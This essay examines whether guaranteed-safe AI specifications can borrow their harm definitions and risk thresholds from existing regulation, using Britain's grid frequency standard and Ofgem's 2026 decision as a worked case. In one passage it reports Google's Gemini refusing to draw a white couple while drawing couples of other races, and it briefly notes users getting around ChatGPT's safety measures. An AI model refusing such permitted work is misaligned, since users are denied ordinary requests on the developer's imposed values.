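# Existing regulatory standards as safety specifications for guaranteed-safe AI: do they settle the value question or hide it?

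## What a guaranteed-safe AI system needs someone to decide

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches in which developers try to prove, against a mathematical model of the world, that an AI system keeps the risk of harm below a stated limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family, and contrasted it with the usual practice of testing a model before release. Testing can show that a fault exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence that a system is safe. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have to offer better evidence than that, and the paper argues that developers of comparably dangerous AI should have to as well.

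A proof that an AI system is safe has to show that the system stays within some limit, and somebody has to choose that limit. One proposal is to take it from existing safety standards for aviation, nuclear power, electricity, cars or medicine. This may settle the value question or only hide it, depending on what has to be chosen.

### The three parts

One possible use of GS AI is a controller for Britain's electricity grid. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme on GS AI and lists grid balancing among its possible applications. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. The current alternates at about 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency starts to fall when a large power station disconnects. The inertia of heavy spinning machines slows the fall, and fast-acting sources such as batteries can stop it by supplying power. The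 controller sets how much of each to keep ready, which costs money.

The first part of a GS AI system is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would cover how often each power station fails, how fast the frequency falls at a given level of inertia, and how the batteries respond. The second part is the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable and with what probability. It might say, for example, that the frequency may drop below 49.2 hertz no more than once in a set number of years. The third part, the verifier, checks whether the controller meets the specification relative to the world model. It may produce a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

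An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols. A policy π (the controller) picks actions based on past observations and actions. For each state and action, a world model *m* gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one, because the modeller may not know which is right. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if V(π, *m*) lies in "some permissible set", which the appendix takes as given. For the grid, ψ might be the probability of a drop below 49.2 hertz within a year, and the permissible set would be everything from zero up to the chosen limit.

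Under Definition 3.1, in the main text, the specification "encodes societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The definition's other two criteria are technical. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, and the world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Since collective deliberation is an ideal rather than a requirement, a controller could still have a flawless proof if a single engineer had chosen its risk limit.

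### ARIA's sample formula

The choices are easier to see in a concrete specification. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of the ARIA programme, gives one. Lightly transcribed, it runs:

E over ω of [ there is a v in V such that Harmed(v) under AIController, and not Harmed(v) under DoNothing ] < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one complete outcome of the unknowns, including which power stations fail, how hard the wind blows and when people switch their kettles on. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI controller in charge and once with a controller that does nothing. The bracket is true if at least one individual v is harmed in the first run but not in the second. Averaging over every ω gives the probability that the bracket is true, which must stay below one in ten thousand.

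Dalrymple offers this as an illustration of what a specification might require, not as a policy proposal. But someone has to make the same decisions for any specification of this type, and none of them is mathematical.

For the predicate "Harmed", somebody has to write a harm definition, the part of the specification that defines which outcomes count as harm, to whom, and compared with what. A later edition of Dalrymple's thesis uses "Injured" as its example predicate instead. That is a large change for a grid controller, because a blackout that spoils a shop's frozen stock and costs its staff a day's wages has, on most views, harmed people but injured nobody. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, with edge cases in which people disagree about whether anyone was harmed at all.

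Someone must also decide who belongs in V, the set of those who count. British law already contains one answer for electricity. *The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002* define "danger" to include danger to persons, livestock or domestic animals from shock, burns, injury, mechanical movement, fire or explosion. So a farmer's cow is in V and a wild deer, as far as that wording goes, is not. That line can be defended, but someone had to choose where to draw it. The same definition does not mention the person whose medical equipment stops in a power cut, because the Regulations treat interruption of supply as a separate thing to prevent.

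The baseline, DoNothing, matters more than it seems to. A national grid that nobody balances will soon fail, so in the second run of the model, nearly everyone whom a blackout can hurt gets hurt. The condition "not Harmed under DoNothing" is therefore false for them, and the AI controller could black out the country without breaching the limit. The obvious fix is to compare the AI with the present human control room, but the formula doesn't offset losses with gains. If the AI halves the number of people whom blackouts hurt, but those it does hurt are different people, every such run still counts against it.

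*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) illustrates this problem with a military drone that is meant to bomb a rebel camp but hits a refugee camp instead. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway. Compared with doing nothing, the strike made no refugee worse off, yet the intuition that it harmed them is strong. In another case, a hospital uses an AI system that reads brain scans better than doctors do overall, but the system misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. Even if the family and the hospital agree on all the medical facts, the family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes that could have occurred under its policy of using the better system.

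Beckers and his co-authors handle such cases with a "default utility", a level of well-being against which outcomes are compared. Roughly, an event harms someone when it causes their outcome to fall below the default. People may dispute what the default should be, but Beckers and his co-authors see this as an advantage, because the dispute is then about a specific term in the mathematics. Richens, Beard and Thompson reply in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that an action can cause someone's utility to fall below the default without being something we would want to call a harm. A developer looking for the correct formula will therefore have to choose among several.

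10⁻⁴ is the risk threshold, the highest probability or frequency of harm that the specification allows. The thesis doesn't derive it, which is reasonable for an illustration. More importantly, the number means little without the rest of the specification. The condition in brackets is true whether the controller harms one person or a million, so a single threshold covers accidents of every size. Engineers in other fields often use a societal risk curve, a graph that shows, for each N, how often accidents that kill at least N people may happen. Whoever draws the curve must also decide how much worse one large accident is than several small ones that kill the same number of people in total.

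The formula doesn't specify the period to which the one-in-ten-thousand limit applies. If each ω covers a year, the limit permits one harmful year in ten thousand on average. If each ω covers half an hour, the same limit permits nearly two harmful half-hours a year on average, because a year contains 17,520 of them. Each person's risk also depends on how many people a failure harms. If harm always strikes one person at a time out of N, the average person's risk stays below 10⁻⁴ divided by N. If a failure harms everybody at once, each person's risk can approach the full 10⁻⁴. The total risk also grows with the number of copies. A thousand controllers that are each exactly at the limit and fail independently have nearly a one in ten chance, together, of harming somebody.

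### What the proof leaves open

Suppose a verifier proves that the grid controller meets its specification, and someone then loosens the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². The proof still holds, since any probability below 10⁻⁴ is also below 10⁻², but many worse controllers now pass too. The mathematics is equally sound with either threshold and does not determine which one is right, or what V, "Harmed" and the baseline should be. A proof establishes that a controller meets a specification relative to a world model. The specification is a premise of that proof, so the proof cannot justify it.

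Errors in the world model can at least be quantified, but there is no similar way to discount a guarantee for having left the wrong people out of V. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, so a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and a year of half-hourly steps, that is about 98.3%. The remaining 1.7% is far larger than 10⁻⁴, so a threshold as strict as ARIA's sample needs a very good world model.

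"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" acknowledges that someone must make these decisions. It lists as a benefit of GS AI that developers must write down their assumptions, so that regulators and the public can challenge them, as already happens in other safety-critical industries. This is an advantage over a model whose developer cannot say what "safe" means, but it depends on someone outside the company reading the specification and being able to recognise a value choice in it.

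### Taking the answer from an existing standard

A sectoral standard is a safety requirement already in force in one industry through law, regulators' guidance or a technical standard that regulators recognise. These three forms differ a good deal in who writes them and how binding they are, and British electricity law has an example of each.

The top layer is a statute, the Electricity Act 1989, in which Parliament gave a minister powers to make regulations. The minister used them to make the 2002 Regulations, which require companies to build and maintain their equipment so as to prevent danger "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that sets no numerical limit. The next layer is a guide that the government's Engineering Inspectorate wrote to clarify what companies must do to demonstrate compliance. The most detailed layer is technical standards, including BS 7671, the British Standard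 for electrical installations, which the Regulations cite by name. Where the Regulations demand compliance with a particular standard, they also accept an equivalent from another country's national standards body, so a committee abroad can write the text that satisfies British law.

The limit on frequency drops takes effect differently, through the licence of the system operator, NESO. The licence requires NESO to follow a technical document called the Security and Quality of Supply Standard. Since 2020, that standard has included a regular report in which NESO sets out which frequency risks it will guard against and at what cost. The industry added the report after an incident in August 2019 that affected over a million customers. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) shows how one of these risk levels is set. NESO proposed to run the grid with less inertia,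 which would save up to £96 million a year, and to buy an extra 200 megawatts of fast response. NESO calculated that the risk of a drop below 49.2 hertz would fall from once in 7.3 years to once in 23.

NESO's consultation drew seven responses. On the panel that looks after the standard, four voting members supported the proposal and three abstained. Ofgem, the energy regulator, then ran its own consultation, in which about a third of the fifteen respondents were in favour, and commissioned an independent review from Professor Keith Bell. Ofgem refused approval in December 2025. NESO then submitted more evidence and a slower timetable, and Ofgem approved the plan on 28 May 2026.

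"Once in 23 years" is now settled in a thin sense, because a body with legal authority has adopted the plan, NESO must carry it out, and there is a known procedure for changing it. For GS AI, settling a value question has to mean more than this, namely resolving it by a decision that those affected have good reason to treat as binding. Whether they have such reason depends on the decision's legitimacy, which is the standing it has with the people it binds because of how it was made and whether they can contest it. The Ofgem decision has published reasons, a record of objections, and an earlier refusal that changed the outcome, all of which count in its favour. But very few people took part, and most of the argument concerned models and evidence. Bell's review also recommended that NESO lead a sector-wide discussion of what counts as acceptable risk, which suggests that not everyone thought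 the matter closed.

A developer of a grid controller could simply write "no more than once in 23 years" into the safety specification. This is inheritance, which means taking the harm definition or the risk threshold of an AI specification from a sectoral standard. The idea is nearly explicit in the GS AI literature. ARIA says it aims for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems of comparable danger to meet standards at least as strict as those in these industries.

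Adopting a threshold without its definition of harm makes little sense. One drop below 49.2 hertz every 23 years is a yearly frequency of about 4.3%, more than four hundred times ARIA's sample figure of 10⁻⁴, if that figure is also yearly. This does not mean the grid is four hundred times too dangerous, because such a drop is a technical event that may hurt nobody. The developer would still have to specify how a drop in hertz translates into harm to people.

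The opposite worry is laundering, which means presenting a contestable value choice as a neutral technical requirement, so that readers can't see who made it or why. The same number can be used with or without laundering, depending on what the AI system's safety certificate includes. If the certificate refers readers to the Ofgem decision, with its abstentions and its £96 million, they can see who chose the level and argue with them. If the certificate records only that the controller is provably safe, the result still depends on that choice, but readers have no way of finding it.

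### Why the specification now carries more of the weight

For most of the history of formal verification, the proof was the hard part. Even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour to prove, so few people had reason to worry about whether a proven specification was the right one. AI systems now write formal proofs quickly, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote one, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. People still have to read the specification, but not the proof.

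*Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis of the ARIA programme (May 2026), draws this conclusion explicitly. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". As evidence of the pace in software, she cites Claude Opus 4.6, which autonomously rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, work estimated to take human engineers two to seventeen weeks. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri sees the same bottleneck in ordinary programming, where verification tools go unused because there are no formal specifications to check against.

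Specifications are scarce, which makes existing sectoral standards attractive. Ammann's thesis also says that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk, and asks how to make those choices legitimate to the people they affect. Dalrymple had already warned, in the later edition of the first thesis, that a recipe for AI systems that certifiably obey arbitrary specifications carries a "substantial risk" that the specifications will not adequately reflect everyone they affect.

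## The case that existing standards settle the question

Regulated industries have an answer to Dalrymple's worry that a specification may fail to reflect the people it affects. Those people elect governments, which set up regulators, who have already decided what counts as danger and how much of it to allow. A developer who faithfully copies those decisions has no value question left to answer.

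Nobody seems to have fully defended the claim that existing standards settle the value question. The nearest arguments come from legal scholars who want AI systems to obey existing law, and from GS AI researchers who admire how other industries handle risk. The strong version of the claim is therefore a reconstruction, and the literature supports some parts of it much better than others.

### Who has a mandate to choose

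Suppose an engineer at the company that builds the grid controller writes the harm definition herself. She has to decide whose views count, how to find out what those people think, and how to combine their answers into one rule. Seth Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation, and Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, uses his list to show how much someone takes on by trying to build society's values into an AI system. A survey of bill-payers leaves out their children, for example, and a survey that mentions the price of backup power before blackouts may well get a different answer from one that mentions blackouts first. Nobody appointed the engineer to make these choices, and the people they affect can't vote her out.

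Nay would take the values from public law instead, which he calls "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed". He prefers legislation to opinion polls because legislators risk their jobs when they misjudge the public, whereas poll results depend heavily on wording. He extends this to risk, since a ban on using a phone while driving shows how seriously legislators take that danger. Because no ranking of risks is objectively correct, Nay looks to legislation, and to the regulations that experts write under it, to learn how citizens trade risks against benefits. Of these authors, he comes closest to arguing for inheriting a risk threshold.

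Nay also gives six reasons for not starting from moral philosophy. No ethical theory is precise enough to build from, none has been rigorously tested, and philosophers have no settled precedents. Even if developers agreed on a theory, they would have no way to persuade everyone else to accept it, and no process for revising it as morals change. His last reason is that companies want to avoid liability, so they will deploy a law-abiding AI more readily than a more ethical one that costs them money. He also rejects the idea of a "council on AI ethics" whose decisions everyone affected would respect, calling it "not even remotely practical".

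In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which developers chose the values. In early 2024, Google tried to make the pictures from its Gemini model more diverse. The model then drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and refused to draw a white couple while it drew couples of other races. Many people concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. O'Keefe and his co-authors also don't think an AI agent should simply obey its user, since some users are criminals. They want a constraint stricter than the user's wishes and more legitimate than the developer's values, and they argue that law is the best candidate. In the United States, a bill needs the approval of two chambers with different electorates, and independent courts can then interpret it or strike it down.

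Courts also matter for a safety specification. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting that ARIA supported, lists four advantages of law over morality: legitimacy, a short list of authoritative sources, precision, and procedures for resolving disputes. A court can decide a dispute between a farmer and a network company about whether a fault put a cow in "danger", but if they disagree about what an engineer meant by "Harmed", they can only ask the engineer.

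### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

A number can settle a question between people who disagree about what a life is worth and about how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, explains this through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without sharing any deeper principle. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. People can likewise agree on a 60 mph speed limit without having much of a theory of punishment.

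People could accept the limit on frequency drops in the same way, without agreeing on the reasons for it. One person might accept "once in 23 years" because she worries about neighbours who depend on medical equipment at home. Another might accept it because he cares mainly about his bill and thinks more protection would cost more than it is worth.

Sunstein's most relevant example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set whatever sentences would best deter crime, but nobody had the evidence to link small changes in punishment to changes in crime. So the Commission gave up on theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. A developer who takes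 a threshold from an existing standard is likewise relying on past practice instead of first principles.

Two of the advantages Sunstein lists apply here. People with limited time can rely on precedent and save their effort for new problems. Those on the losing side also lose less: "They lose a decision, but not the world." An engineer who derived her threshold from utilitarianism would in effect be telling everyone with a different moral view that their view had lost. She can avoid this by copying the regulator's number.

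Sunstein wrote mainly about judges, who he thinks should avoid grand theories partly because they are unelected. He sees no such taboo in democratic politics. His argument therefore fits the engineer fairly well, since she is also unelected and has to decide on a deadline. It fits the legislators and regulators who set the standard less well, because one purpose of democratic politics is to argue about fundamental values.

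A specification also contains more than legislators agreed on. Sunstein notes that they often agree only on a phrase such as "a margin of safety" and leave an agency to work out what it means. The British electricity regulations use a similar phrase, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament's consent to that wording isn't consent to any number, so the number needs support of its own. Sunstein wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree about an abstraction can still agree on a more particular question, but they don't always. Responses to Ofgem's consultation on the frequency plan, for example, were split.

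Agreement on what a rule means also doesn't make the rule good. Sunstein imagines a rule that nobody under twenty may work. Everyone could agree on what it means, and it would still be unjust and inefficient. He also acknowledges that the Sentencing Commission, by averaging judges' past sentences, may have reproduced their ignorance or prejudice.

### The same risk, whoever causes it

A blackout harms its victims just as much whether software or a tired control-room engineer caused it, so it seems that the law should allow the same risk in both cases. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for something close to this when they propose duties for AI agents "of similar breadth to the legal obligations applicable to humans". But breadth concerns which duties apply, and an AI could have all the same duties as a person and still face a stricter limit on risk. Defenders of the strong view therefore need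 a separate argument for equal limits.

The best reason to hold AI to an existing standard is that a stricter limit for AI can leave people less safe. Suppose human operators cause a harmful blackout in three years out of a hundred, and an AI controller would do so in two. If the regulator set a limit of one for AI alone, the AI would be rejected and the public would still face the higher risk from human operators.

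Some scholars think equal treatment is too lenient. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings an argument that human conduct may be too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. They also describe a proposal to call an AI's behaviour unreasonable if it injures people at a higher rate than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. That combined rate would fall as safer AI systems took over more of the work, so a system that passed one year could fail a few years later. Dalrymple and colleagues also leave room for stricter limits, since they ask for standards "at least as strict" as those in other industries. A defender of equal limits can accept all this as a reason to tighten the standard for everyone, but the existing limit would then be only a starting point.

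### The cost of reopening the question

Ofgem's long process for approving the frequency plan changed how one industry handles one kind of risk, and each month of delay cost up to £8 million in lost savings. A developer who wanted new public debates on aircraft, cars and medical devices would need a similar process in each field, and probably several, because every field has more than one kind of harm.

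This would also remove one of the main economic attractions of GS AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once satisfactory specifications and scalable ways to verify them exist, checking each new AI system will cost much less than it does at first. That saving depends on reusing the specifications. If every new system reopens the debate about acceptable risk, the cheaper checks have to wait for that expensive debate to finish.

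A fresh debate would also attract lobbyists, and AI companies would have the strongest motive to take part and plenty of money to do so. When regulators set most of the existing limits, no AI company had a product to protect. This is a real advantage of old standards, although electricity companies, airlines and carmakers could already lobby over them. Nay makes a related complaint about companies that "dictate their ethics by fiat", but the point about lobbying over technical limits is part of the reconstruction.

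The argument from cost is weaker than it looks, because a debate can be worth paying for, as when Ofgem's refusal made NESO revise its plan. Even if a new debate would waste money, that gives people a reason to hope that the old decision carries over to AI, but no reason to think that it does.

### How far the authors go

Dalrymple and colleagues claim that GS AI makes democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can challenge assumptions that developers have written down. They take probabilistic safety assessment as their model, in which engineers calculate how often various kinds of accidents are likely to happen and explain why the system meets "the required societal risk thresholds".

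In this description, society has already fixed the thresholds, and the argument is about whether the system meets them, as we would expect if existing standards settle the question. Some of the paper's examples also suggest that specifications inherit existing rules. The specification for a self-driving car may include rules about lawful driving, and the one for a data centre includes compliance with legal caps on computing power. But the paper's definition of GS AI includes a call for collective deliberation about the risk criteria, which would be odd if existing standards had already settled them. People can also be free to challenge a decision that they have no reason to treat as binding.

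Two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, spoke in similar terms in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the paper. Ammann cited bridges and nuclear plants as examples of engineering with clear expectations about acceptable risk. Goldhaber imagined an AI system for power infrastructure with a one-in-a-million chance of operating outside its specification, and said that such estimates would give society "a handle on how safe an AI system is". People need this information before they can judge a limit, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to set one.

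The legal scholars say much more about authority, but they are skeptical of formal rules. Nay argues that nobody can write down in advance the "if-then" rules that would provably make an AI behave well, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. He wants AI systems to learn from flexible legal standards, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, and from how courts apply them. O'Keefe and colleagues also distinguish their proposal from the older idea of hard-coding a few formal rules, because AI systems can now read the law themselves. A GS AI specification is much closer to those hard-coded rules. Nay hopes that AI would keep up with the law as legislators revise it, but this depends on the AI reading the law. With a GS AI specification, somebody has to rewrite the formula and run the verifier again when a regulator amends a standard.

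They also acknowledge that the law itself has limits. Nay concedes that it partly reflects who has held political power. O'Keefe and his co-authors say that following the law may not always be enough. In a reply posted under *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the idea, O'Keefe wrote that obeying all laws seems "both hard and unnecessary". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls compliance with law a "lower bound". Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats democratic representation as something that both law and AI alignment still have to ensure.

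More importantly, O'Keefe and his co-authors have mainly constitutional and criminal law in mind. To show that new laws reflect "widespread social consensus", they quote Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), in which he objected that Congress had left too much of its lawmaking to the Attorney General. Sectoral standards depend on delegation, often to a regulator and then to a technical committee, so a good argument for the legitimacy of statutes may not apply to them.

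### The argument in five premises

The strong view comes down to this:

1. The people who set the standard had the authority to decide what it decides.
2. The firms that it regulates did not bend the decision in their own favour.
3. The public still accepts the level of risk that it allows.
4. The standard fits an AI system as well as it fits the people and machines that its authors had in mind.
5. The formal specification means what the standard means.

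Therefore, the people whom the AI system affects have good reason to treat its harm definition and risk threshold as binding.

The conclusion needs all five, including authority. If a trade association with no public role had set the limit on frequency drops, a patient who relied on a ventilator at home and objected to the limit would have no reason to treat the association's decision as final, even if most people were happy with it. If a lawful regulator had set the limit using inflated cost figures from the companies, the decision would still be legally valid. But people defer to a regulator because they expect it to weigh their interests against the real costs, and it couldn't do that with false figures.

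The argument needs the premise that the public accepts the limit, though a defender might like to drop this premise most, since an unpopular law binds people until someone repeals it. That reason applies to the grid's present operators, but the developer wants to extend the limit to a kind of system that the regulator may never have considered. If the public would now reject the limit, an old decision is a poor reason to extend it.

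Even a sound standard can fit AI badly. A limit for each control room may keep the total risk low because separate teams make separate mistakes. But if every control room runs a copy of the same AI, one flaw can cause all of them to fail on the same day. The translation can also fail, even if the standard is sound and fits AI. If the engineer lists only people in V and leaves out the farmer's cow, the verifier will prove that the controller complies with a rule that no minister made.

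The arguments for the strong view support some of these premises better than others. The point about mandates supports the premise that the people who wrote the standard had the authority to do so. Sunstein helps explain how a divided public could accept a single limit, and equal treatment gives a reason to apply that limit to AI if the AI creates the same kind of risk as a person would. None of these arguments does much to show that regulated firms didn't influence the decision or that the formula matches the standard's text.

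Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true. The real figure may be higher because the premises are probably linked: a regulator that has resisted the industry is also more likely to have kept the public's trust. Someone could also accept everything about the standard itself and still doubt that it fits an AI or keeps its meaning when translated. They would say the standard settles the question for today's control room but leaves it open for the AI controller.

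## The case that existing standards launder the question

People can ask whether they should defer to a limit only if they know that somebody chose it. Critics worry that inheriting a limit from an existing standard hides that choice. Even if all five premises of the strong view are true, the public may have no way to check them.

This can happen without anyone lying. NESO, the grid's operator, arrived at "once in 23 years" by calculating what its frequency plan would do. An engineer who needs a threshold for the grid controller copies the figure into her specification as a line of mathematics. She leaves out the £96 million saving, the abstentions and Ofgem's first refusal because they have no place in a formula. She also turns NESO's forecast of the plan's effect into a limit on the risk that the public should have to bear.

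She then has to name the property her formula defines, and the natural name is Safe. When the verifier finishes, the last line of the proof is Safe(controller). A proof checker would accept the same proof whatever the property was called, but the name greatly affects how people treat the result. Her company prints "proved safe" on the certificate, and a foreign official who reads it requires every grid controller in his country to meet the same "proven" limit. By then, finding the abstentions would take historical research.

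Copying a number into an ordinary manual also hides how it was chosen, but a proof gives the number added authority. A bill-payer can argue that Ofgem made the wrong decision, but if she objects to a theorem, people will assume that she hasn't understood it. So a limit that divided Ofgem's consultees becomes hard to question, even though the proof gives no reason to accept it. Dalrymple and colleagues offer their guarantee only "relative to the world model", and people who call a system "proved safe" leave out that qualification.

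### Why officials reach for numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials rely on calculation largely because others distrust them. Porter restates the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), saying that members of a close-knit group can settle matters by judgment, but outsiders suspect that such judgment is arbitrary. Officials who face powerful outsiders therefore adopt explicit rules so that their decisions don't seem to be their own.

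His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they rarely checked its calculations closely. A 1936 law required the benefits of every flood-control project to exceed its costs. Power companies that disliked public dams, and railroads that disliked canals, sent representatives to hearings to attack the Corps's figures.

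The worst fight was over the Kings River in California, where the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same dam. Under a presidential directive, the project was to go to one or the other depending on whether flood control or irrigation brought more benefit. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the two methods gave contradictory answers. The open fighting lasted more than a decade, and it seemed that only uniform methods could prevent another dispute like it.

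Porter agrees with critics that officials used cost-benefit analysis "to contain or bypass public debate", but he doesn't think it created a new ruling class of experts. Economists gained influence because people assumed the rules left economists nothing to decide, which he calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Economists still made judgments, but these were harder to see. He makes the same point about accountants, whose apparently routine computations conceal "surreptitious acts of judgment".

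The engineer is in a similar position. Anyone can question her right to set a threshold she invented, but if she copies one from a standard, she can answer that she only followed the standard. She can say this even though she chose which standard to follow, which number to take from it and how to turn that number into a formula.

Porter also describes how disagreement can disappear when a method moves from one field to another. In the early twentieth century, statisticians argued fiercely about how to draw conclusions from data, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a rival to R. A. Fisher's approach. Psychologists, sociologists and economists then wrote textbooks that mostly blended the schools and presented the result simply as statistics. Students learned that there was one correct way to analyse data and that departing from it was sloppy or dishonest. Porter attributes the myth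 of a single method to researchers "who did not know too much mathematics". A developer who knows little about electricity regulation could just as innocently treat one contested figure as *the* safety limit.

But his history also contains the best evidence against the critics. Because the Corps relied on numbers, its opponents could make it explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rate assumptions. They rarely won, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend its discretion. Critics can challenge a GS AI developer's written specification in the same way, which they couldn't do with an engineer's unwritten hunch. Still, the Corps's opponents were railroads, power companies and a rival agency, all of which could afford experts. A patient who depends on a ventilator at home can't, so she needs the developer to show where the number came from.

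### The reply that every specification has values

Technical standards appeal to AI policymakers for much the same reason that numbers appealed to the Corps. In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) writes that standards seem to offer "plug-and-play guardrails" that are neutral on contested values and avoid the burden of legislation. She uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that standards are "neither objective nor neutral". People in particular institutions write them under political and economic pressure, and make value choices in the process.

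She adds that admitting this may make standards less useful. A standard is attractive because people can apply one best formula everywhere. Once they know the formula reflects one institution's choices, they have a reason to want a different one. This gives a GS AI developer a commercial motive to leave the standard's history off a certificate. If the certificate shows that a British regulator accepted a trade-off between blackouts and bills, a buyer abroad may reasonably ask why their country should accept it too.

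Defenders of inheritance can reply that every specification embodies somebody's values. If the engineer doesn't use Ofgem's number, she will have to use her own, a philosopher's, or one from an opinion poll, and none of these is neutral either. On this view, inheritance is no worse than the alternatives.

This is a good answer to the charge that borrowing a standard is biased. A critic who rejects a standard only because it contains values would have to reject every possible specification. An objection to a particular standard needs to show that its values are worse than those of an available alternative, perhaps because of who sat on the committee that wrote it.

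But the reply doesn't answer the charge of concealment. A developer can disclose or hide where a specification's values came from, and the fact that every specification contains values doesn't justify hiding their source.

Taking a threshold from a regulator can make the value judgement behind it easier or harder to see than inventing one. An invented threshold has no consultation or published reasons behind it, but readers can see that the engineer made it up. Ofgem's figure has a long public record, which makes it easier to scrutinise if the developer cites that record. If she doesn't, readers can more easily mistake the figure for a fact about the grid.

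### From "acceptable" to "trustworthy"

The European Union's AI Act shows how a label can hide a value judgment. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, studied the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more, and it equated being trustworthy with having acceptable risks. Any risk remaining in a high-risk system had to be "acceptable", and the authors point out that deciding what is acceptable requires a normative judgment.

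The proposed EU AI Act left the judgment of which risks are acceptable mainly to the companies developing the systems, many of which could assess their own products instead of hiring an outside auditor. It gave no defined role to the people an AI system makes decisions about. Laux and his co-authors object that if developers make this judgment, the public needs a reason to trust it, and calling the product trustworthy doesn't provide one. The adopted Act still uses risk as the basis for signalling trustworthiness, according to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (2024), and high-risk systems carry the CE mark to show that they conform. A "proved safe" label would likewise show that a system conforms to a specification, which defines what counts as safe.

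It is less clear how much such a label sways people. Laux and colleagues review a study in which Kennedy and co-authors found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, even an expert's, and more weight to an expert's decision if an algorithm had advised on it. But Yalcin and co-authors found that US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. Neither study tested reactions to a mathematical proof, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that a proof would make people defer to a borrowed limit.

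The AI Act relies on standards bodies for much of its detail. Article 10, for example, requires developers to look for certain biases in their data and reduce them, but *Standardised bias?* notes that it leaves much of the technical detail to these bodies. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) considers how standards bodies could handle the questions this leaves open. They could answer the questions themselves, but technical committees tend to exclude the public, so their answers would lack democratic legitimacy. They could also adopt whatever consensus they find, as one major body has done for most of its history.

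Laux and colleagues warn that tracking consensus would create "a false sense of safety", because the process can fail and it passes the hard questions down to AI developers and users. The agreements Sunstein describes can do the same when they cover only a phrase such as "so far as is reasonably practicable". The developer may then choose a number herself and present it as the standard's.

The charge is stronger for some standards than for others. Engineers have no special insight into fairness, which worries Laux and his co-authors, but they do know more than most people about electric shocks. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* (2025) calls for reform of European standard-setting, yet says it works well for minimum levels of health and safety. For the grid, this is more reassuring about a rule on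 how to insulate a cable than about a figure that trades the risk of blackouts against people's bills.

### Telling laundering from honest borrowing

The third pathway that Laux and his co-authors consider, and the one they favour, is "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would require minimum levels of testing, documentation and public reporting, and would leave the ethical decisions to local people with the legitimacy to make them. A similar idea gives a test for inheritance. A developer has borrowed a value honestly if a person whom the system affects can find out:

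1. who chose it;
2. why they chose it;
3. what they rejected;
4. how to contest it.

She needs to know who chose the value, so she can judge whether they had the authority, and why they chose it, so she can judge whether their reasons apply to an AI controller. She also needs to see the options they rejected, which show that the value could have been different. Finally, she needs a way to contest the value, because otherwise she can't act on this information.

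Suppose the grid controller comes with a certificate that consists of two words:

> Proved safe.

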